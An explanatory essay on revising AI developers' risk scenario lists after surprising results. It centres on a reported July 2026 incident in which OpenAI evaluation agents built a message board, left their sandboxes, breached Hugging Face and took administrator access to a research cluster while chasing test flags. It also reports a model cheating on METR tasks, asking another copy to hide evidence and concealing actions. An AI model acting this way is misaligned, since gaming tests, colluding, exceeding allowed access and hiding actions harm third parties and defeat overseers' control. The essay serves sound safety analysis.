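# How AI developers should revise their risk scenario lists after surprising capability results

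## What a risk scenario list is, and how the Hugging Face breach tested one

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests such models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to something similar.

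Most frameworks list risk scenarios, each describing how something a model can do, or tends to do, could lead to a specific severe harm. Developers more often call these "threat models". Developers also differ in how finely they divide the list. Meta numbers individual scenarios, including one in which small groups of people with low or moderate skill become able to complete complex chemical and biological work, while xAI uses two broad headings, malicious use and loss of control. The scenarios METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer developers cover models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers about their objectives.

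Developers write these lists in advance, so a list can hold only the paths to harm that the developer foresaw. Google DeepMind acknowledges this limit in its framework, where it derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Eventually a test or an incident produces a surprising result, meaning one to which the developer's own recorded expectations gave a low probability. Such a result may change how likely a listed scenario seems, or it may reveal a path to harm that nobody had listed. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and it is not obvious which of these the breach did.

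### One row of OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a scenario connects to tests and safeguards. It covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. Each category has two levels: High, for models that significantly increase existing risks, and Critical, for models that open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI first assigned the Critical level to a model, Astra, in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*.

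A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that limits what a model's actions can affect. Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of the people who built or instructed it.

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
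| Risk: more attacks | Malicious users automate and multiply existing kinds of cyberattack, which may upset the balance between attack and defence |
| Risk: lost oversight | A model that can also act autonomously for long periods gets past OpenAI's own technical limits, such as sandboxing or monitoring, and so compromises OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk |
| Safeguards | Strong security controls; protection against misuse for external deployment; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefence |

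A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a framework requires specific safeguards. OpenAI's staff base the threshold on a risk scenario. They first describe how the harm could happen, then set the threshold at the ability that would meaningfully raise the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves these scenarios.

An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold, usually indirectly. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have crossed the threshold. It uses slower studies, such as having human experts try to misuse the model, to check whether those scores are reliable. Testers try to draw out (or "elicit") the model's full ability. They give it the best available tools and the highest settings, and they use a version that rarely refuses, because a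 determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen in the proposed deployment, matches each to the measures against it, and estimates the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

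Developers base their tests and safeguards on the scenarios they have listed. If a path to harm is missing from the list, they will have no test designed to find it, and any safeguard that blocks it will do so by luck.

OpenAI also keeps a second tier, the Research Categories, for capabilities it is still studying. One, Long-range Autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another, Undermining Safeguards, is the ability and propensity to work against the safeguards placed on a model, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee it. Neither has its own threshold, but both become relevant once a model reaches High in a Tracked Category, when OpenAI must also make a case that its safeguards would hold against a misaligned model.

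### Public lists and private registers

Outsiders can read the framework, which is fairly general. For major deployments, OpenAI also publishes the scope of testing for the model, the evaluations in each Tracked Category, and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. The most detailed record is the risk register, a working list of scenarios with the likelihood, severity, evidence, safeguards and responsible person for each. A developer may keep this information in one document or spread it across several, but outsiders do not see it.

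A second public list from OpenAI gives some idea of how much the company keeps internal. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before the breach, to explain how it meets its obligations in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. One of the new framework's four categories, loss of control, is not a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including cases where a model evades its developer's controls. The new framework also sets a much lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

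In the same document, OpenAI says it develops "risk scenarios and threat models" and estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, among other risks. It publishes none of those estimates, and it describes the document as a public summary of the fuller framework it keeps under the European code. It calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement. Outsiders who want to know what OpenAI expected before July 2026 must therefore rely on the wording of two public lists, which don't include the probabilities.

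### The breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The breach began in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, which gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) a piece of software to exploit. The agent succeeds if it retrieves a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards their deployment needs, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The cybersecurity row depends on tests of this kind. The agents in this evaluation had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

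Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that also took part. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately and without internet access. Many of them had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and tasks from this set made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

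The agents could discuss them because, on 8 July, one agent left a message in an internal service that the others could also reach. Others found it, and agents began using the service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work. Agents also got onto the internet. On 10 July one found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board, and by the next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They then widened their access and obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data. Between 13 and 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

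The best outside account of the numbers is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the board. Those agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, over 90 per cent joined. A few read the board, described the activity in their written reasoning as unethical, and stayed out.

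Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed to attack primarily to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route, so they searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the effort did not raise the agents' scores.

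OpenAI's emphasis is a little different. It names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The accounts are compatible if the search for solutions took agents outside their sandboxes and worry about the scorer kept them going after they had their flags. The difference matters less to scenario writers than what the accounts share, which is that the agents were trying to pass a test and no human attacker was directing them.

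"Motive" here is inferred from what the agents wrote in their reasoning and to each other. The investigators had over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days on site and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents succeeded in disguising some of their actions, always on a small scale. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, for which the main source is OpenAI.

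OpenAI saw signs of those earlier incidents weeks before it connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. As early as late May, while the company was still training the models, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI's security staff treated this as a security incident, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents to the intrusion the next day.

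Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, which said that the company learned it was responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered a faster response.

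One of the three investigators titled her personal account of the attack *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI has not published the probabilities needed to tell whether the attack was a surprising result for the company in the strict sense, but its conduct suggests that it was. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, and it restarted the evaluations days after the outage.

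### Was the scenario on the list?

Did the breach make a listed scenario more likely, or did it show that one was missing?

There is a good case that OpenAI's list already included this scenario. The High cybersecurity row describes models that get past sandboxing or monitoring, which is what happened. The loss-of-control category in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that evade their developer's controls. The *Preparedness Framework* lists an attempt to escape a container, a form of isolation much like a sandbox, as evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI was also already using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.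 On this view, OpenAI had foreseen the danger but misjudged how likely it was or where it would arise.

The details of the row fit the breach less well. The row covers what a model can do, whereas the breach depended on hundreds of agents pooling their work. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the results alone. The nearest entry, under Undermining Safeguards, mentions collusion with overseeing models but not among agents that are supposed to work separately. The row also describes lost oversight as a threat to OpenAI's control over its own risks, but in July much of the damage fell on another company. Finally, the row requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test involving tens of thousands of agents counts as one. If it does not, the row did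 not require that protection for the test, even though it described the danger that appeared there.

The breach itself was not a severe harm by either document's definition. Nobody died, and no published account puts the losses near a billion dollars. The breach is evidence about how a severe harm might happen, and people can disagree about which scenario it supports.

What OpenAI's staff should do next depends on whether the scenario was on the list. If it was, they need to raise its probability and check the existing safeguards. If it wasn't, they need to write an entry, work out how to test for it, and choose a probability without an earlier figure to start from. The company has to answer this question in some form because it is already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August.

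## Checking what the surprising result shows

Before changing the list, a developer needs to check whether the surprising result reflects a stronger model. The score may also come from a faulty test, a change in the software around the model, or cheating by the model. In June 2026 testers got figures for one model that differed more than twentyfold depending on how they treated cheating. In September another model's best score rose 37 points when its testers changed the software that passed it the tasks. The developer's staff should therefore look up what they had predicted, examine the test, separate the effect of the set-up from that of the model, look for cheating, and run the test again.

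### What the developer expected

People misremember what they expected, so a claim that a result was surprising needs a written forecast to support it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the same survey, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached this level.

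A median date after 2030 shows that the typical respondent gave less than even odds to anything earlier, but not whether they gave April 2025 a chance of one in five or one in a thousand. A developer should instead record a probability for a specific result, such as a 5 per cent chance that its next model scores above 60 per cent on a named test. The forecast should also specify the test set-up and how cheating will count.

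METR has published expectations of roughly this kind. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development was very unlikely to bring models close to automating AI research or copying themselves beyond human control, unless progress departed sharply from the trend. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tested whether the model was the incremental improvement it had assumed, and extended its assessment to the following six months.

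How surprising a result is also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, after studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. If those figures measure the same thing, the finding was a large surprise to Greenblatt and a modest one to Anthropic, and Anthropic's own expectation is what matters for its register. A result that surprises the staff can still fit a listed scenario well, so they must separately ask how probable it was under each scenario.

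### Whether the test is sound

A model can earn a high score legitimately, but on a test that measures something narrower than the harm in question. For example, in the summer after o3 matched the virologists, a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, while the other also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts beforehand, which they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the group with AI to finish the three core tasks, against 12 per cent of the group without it. In fact, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI finished them, against 6.6 per cent of the group without it.

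The experts had underestimated how well AI would answer written troubleshooting questions, and forecasters then overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. A developer that read the first result as proof that novices could now make viruses would have raised the wrong probability, or raised it too far. But the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, because those percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. It was also limited to models from mid-2025.

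Small tests can mislead in a similar way. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented beneath the post that the set held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the leading models before it had solved three between them. The forecast was still too low, but solving two more problems is weak evidence of a large jump in capability.

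### Set-up or model: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves.

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per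 cent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48 per cent.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tested it on both harnesses with games it does not publish in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. On the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own settings, Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent, and it cost less to run. These scores came at different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level on both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

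Many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large gain and is explained by the change of model. The further rise to 99.9 per cent came from the change of harness.

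Developers need both scores. A forecast based on Standard scores can be tested only against another Standard score. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do with good tools, so the higher score is the relevant one, especially when ordinary customers already have the settings that produced it. Elicitation matters before a surprise as well as after it, because if testers get too little out of one model and then fix the harness, the next model will seem to have improved more than it has. Rerunning the older model in the new set-up shows how much of the improvement is real.

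The Astra runs also show roughly whether the result repeats. Across six levels of reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter scores stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, while the Standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. On Standard, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a low level. A single Standard run could therefore have been very misleading about the model.

Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could finish. But Astra, at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize does not give a probability for its earlier view, so nobody can say how surprised it should have been.

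### Cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to half. It tried to measure Sol's time horizon before the model's release and published the attempt on 26 June 2026. METR (2026) counts exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids as cheating, and Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

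| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved the task honestly |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are typical |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating takes the same ability as doing the work |

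All three assumptions are doubtful. A model that finds a shortcut may also have been able to do the work, so the first figure is probably too low. Leaving out the attempts that used shortcuts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit for the second figure is more than five years of full-time work. The third figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

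METR still had to assess the risk, so it relied on other scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It judged that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That was reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a result might be a break from it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

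Time horizons would need careful handling even if no model cheated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Sol's lowest figure anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Staff who see a tenfold jump should therefore check where on the scale it happened.

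A different kind of measurement can show whether a result holds beyond one test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research work unaided in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. An 11-hour horizon might suggest a much higher rate. One likely reason for the gap is that software can check the answers to many test tasks, while real research often calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

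Outsiders often cannot repeat these checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A developer's own staff can see the unredacted evidence, so they should do the checks.

### When the cheating is the surprise

Sol's score was unusable and gave OpenAI little information about self-improvement, but the behaviour behind it was a warning about a different scenario, in which a model facing a hard task goes outside its permitted limits to pass. METR's June post reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Weeks later, Sol was among the models that broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test.

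At the time, METR took some comfort from the fact that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. The breach weakens that argument, because OpenAI had left its monitors off for those tests. METR also argued that if later models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that point has held up better.

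Cheating should therefore be measured separately from capability. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built CheatBench to measure it. Rates on the test range from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that telling a model to do its own work sometimes reduces cheating. Developers should therefore record the instructions a model received along with its cheating rate, so that the rate can be compared with later ones.

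OpenAI built another such test after the breach, giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorised scope. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. These results, which come from the company's own test, justify lowering the estimate for Astra somewhat but not taking the behaviour off the list.

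An unexpectedly poor result deserves the same scrutiny as an unexpectedly good one, because a model can deliberately score low. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about the test conditions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

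### Acting before the checks are finished

These checks can take weeks, and the model may be in use the whole time. Whether to add a temporary safeguard before the checks are finished depends on the probability that the result is genuine (*p*), the harm expected during the wait if it is (*H*), the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent (*r*) and the cost of the safeguard (*C*). Adding it is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*.

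In the virology forecasts, the experts' median risk rose by 1.2 percentage points a year, or 0.1 points a month. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is 100 expected deaths for each month of waiting. If staff think there is a one in five chance that the result is genuine, and a safeguard would prevent half the harm, a month's protection would prevent 10 expected deaths. This estimate is crude, because the forecasts covered AI as a whole, not one company's model, and the later trial with novices gives reason to lower them. But it shows why a developer should act before it is confident in the result when the scenario is severe. A surprising score in a puzzle game would rarely justify acting as quickly.

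False alarms cut legitimate researchers off from a useful tool, delay releases, and may lead staff to take the next alarm less seriously. Waiting to act on an alarm is most dangerous when the test itself can do damage. Re-running a test is normally a harmless way to check a result, but when OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July, it gave the agents another chance to do damage.

The best temporary safeguards are those a developer can lift if the alarm proves false. It can stop an evaluation, cut the agents off from the network, switch on more monitoring, restrict a capability to vetted users or postpone a release. It can also apply a higher tier's protections while the evidence is incomplete, or tighten its defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The virology experts thought that tighter jailbreak defences and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together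 cut the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. A company can tighten its own defences within days, but making the screening compulsory takes a law.

Other steps are hard to reverse. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them, so publication should wait for the checks. Hastily retraining the model to stop it cheating could remove the signs of the problem without fixing it. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because a model trained that way may learn to hide its intentions. Staff should at least keep the original model and its transcripts so that they can finish the investigation.

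A temporary safeguard also needs an owner, a review date and a stated condition for lifting it. The condition should be a finding, such as a clean repeat of the test, because a deadline can pass before the question is answered. METR's work on Sol did not produce a reliable number, and a developer in that position should keep the safeguard until it has a better test.

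## Updating the probabilities of scenarios already on the list

Once staff trust a result, they need to work out how much to change the probabilities in the risk register. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each hypothesis seemed beforehand with how likely the result would be if that hypothesis were true.

### Bayes' rule with numbers

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a set of tasks that involve writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), and the model solves more than 80 per cent of them. Before the test, staff had written down three hypotheses. "Similar" means the model is about as good at hacking as its predecessor. "Stronger" means it is clearly better but still needs a person's guidance against well-protected systems. "Autonomous" means it can break into such systems on its own. Staff gave these hypotheses probabilities of 0.90,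 0.09 and 0.01, known as priors. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Staff then estimate a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is the probability of getting this result if that hypothesis is true. Here they choose 0.01, 0.2 and 0.8. Likelihoods don't have to add up to one, because each answers a separate question. For a hypothesis *H* and a result *E*, Bayes' rule is:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) ÷ P(*E*)

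P(*E*) is the overall probability of the result across all scenarios on the list. Staff calculate it by multiplying each scenario's prior by its likelihood and adding the products, which gives 0.035. They then divide each product by 0.035 to get the new probabilities, or posteriors.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.26 |
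| Stronger | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.51 |
| Autonomous | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

"Stronger" is now the most probable hypothesis, but the rise in the probability of "autonomous" from 1 to 23 per cent matters more for safety. Suppose the yearly chance that the model contributes to a severe cyberattack is 0.01 per cent if it is similar, 0.1 per cent if it is stronger and 1 per cent if it is autonomous. The overall chance rises about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.28 per cent, and four-fifths of the new total comes from "autonomous", which is still the least likely of the three. A developer that planned only for the most probable hypothesis would overlook most of the risk.

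The likelihoods should also allow for a faulty test. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the answers leaked into the model's training data, and that a model with the answers would score above 80 per cent nine times out of ten, whatever its ability. The likelihood for "similar" then rises from 0.01 to about 0.05, and the posteriors become 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10. A 5 per cent doubt about the test is therefore enough to keep "similar" the most likely scenario. If staff can rule out a leak, the probability of "autonomous" returns to 23 per cent.

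### When every hypothesis made the result unlikely

Now suppose the surprise is instead that agents the developer set up to work separately build a message board and pool their discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The three hypotheses are all about how well one model can hack, so this result is unlikely under each of them. Staff might choose likelihoods of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002.

Bayes' rule then gives posteriors of about 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. The ranking is unchanged, and no probability has moved by more than eight percentage points. The result was nearly impossible under every hypothesis, but anyone who looked only at the posteriors would think that little had happened.

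This happens because the posteriors always add up to one. Unless the developer has reserved some probability for scenarios that aren't on the list, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, however badly they all predicted the result. The warning sign is a low P(*E*), which was 0.035 in the first example and is 0.0011 here, or about one in 900. Staff should record P(*E*) alongside the posteriors.

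Statisticians call this kind of test model checking, where the "model" is a statistical one, meaning the whole set of hypotheses with their priors and likelihoods. George Box argued in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) that scientists need two kinds of inference. In estimation, they assume the model is adequate and work out what the data imply. In criticism, they ask whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. Box imagined an investigator who has three hypotheses and finds that one has a posterior of 0.998. If a fourth hypothesis that nobody had considered is a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the correct posterior for that leading hypothesis is about 0.001.

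A small P(*E*) doesn't by itself show that a list is inadequate, because any result becomes improbable if staff describe it in enough detail. For example, an exact score of 81.3 per cent is unlikely under almost any hypothesis. Box's solution was to add up the probabilities of all outcomes that were no more likely under the model than the one that occurred.

His example works well for a hacking test with ten tasks. Staff expect the model to succeed about 20 per cent of the time, as confidently as if they had already watched 20 attempts. If the model solves three tasks, the check gives 0.42, which is no cause for concern. If it solves eight, the check gives 0.0013. Bayes' rule still gives an average estimated success rate of 40 per cent in that case, but this is far from both the 20 per cent staff expected and the 80 per cent they saw.

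### Whether checking needs a rival hypothesis

Building on Box's work, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that updating can never take people beyond the hypotheses they started with, so they need another way to find out that those hypotheses are inadequate. Early in the twentieth century, physicists knew that Newton's theory had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A developer can likewise conclude that its scenario list is inadequate before anyone can describe what is missing.

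The check can also show what the list is missing. Gelman and Shalizi began their study of American voting with a model in which the gap between rich and poor voters was the same in every state. Graphs showed that the gap was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They expanded the model to let the gap vary by state, without calculating the probability that the old model was true. Staff at a developer can do something similar by reading transcripts and looking for anything that no listed scenario would have led them to expect, such as the messages between agents in July.

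Some Bayesians see no need for a separate check. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Schervish, who held that anyone willing to consider hypotheses outside the current set should add them and recalculate the probabilities. That is sound advice once staff have thought of a new hypothesis, but it does not help them think of one.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, makes a better objection. He agrees that analysts should look for misfits, but he distrusts a low probability that isn't tied to a rival hypothesis, because analysts can choose what to measure. He showed this with data he had generated from a curve. One measure of curvature gave a probability of 0.116, which was too high to reject a straight line. Another measure, which he deliberately picked after looking at the data, gave 0.032 and so counted against the model that had generated the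 data. Kruschke wants analysts to write down an expanded model that includes the suspected pattern and estimate it by Bayes' rule.

In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) keep Bayes' rule as the main method of inference but also want analysts to check their models. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) concede in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* that they have no rule for deciding when a misfit between model and data is large enough to matter.

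A developer should choose the measure and the trigger before the test, which prevents the cherry-picking that worries Kruschke. The trigger will be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer can work out how many false alarms it will cause. If staff check 50 results for each model and investigate whenever the probability is below 1 per cent, they should expect up to one false alarm for every two models, even with a complete list. That rate seems acceptable for severe risks.

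Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, held that posteriors are appropriate only once the model has passed the check. If a result makes the model fail the check, staff should mark the posteriors as provisional and look for a hypothesis that would have predicted the result. Once they have one, they can follow Kruschke's advice and compare it with the others by Bayes' rule.

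### Updating towards a written threshold: Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability updated a scenario already on the list. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. Both concern hardened targets, which are systems with strong defences.

OpenAI had written two conditions before it tested Astra, so the evidence could change its estimate of the model without changing the standard. The first is that the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

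OpenAI had expected rapid progress. It wrote in an earlier post that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. But it published no probability for Critical, so outsiders cannot calculate how surprising the result was.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first finding on 7 August. The night before, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. In the worked example, "autonomous" was similarly far too probable to ignore at 23 per cent, though it was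 not the leading hypothesis.

OpenAI acted on the possibility before it knew the answer, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluation, to every use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. Not all of the tightening was due to Astra, since the Hugging Face breach had already led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks.

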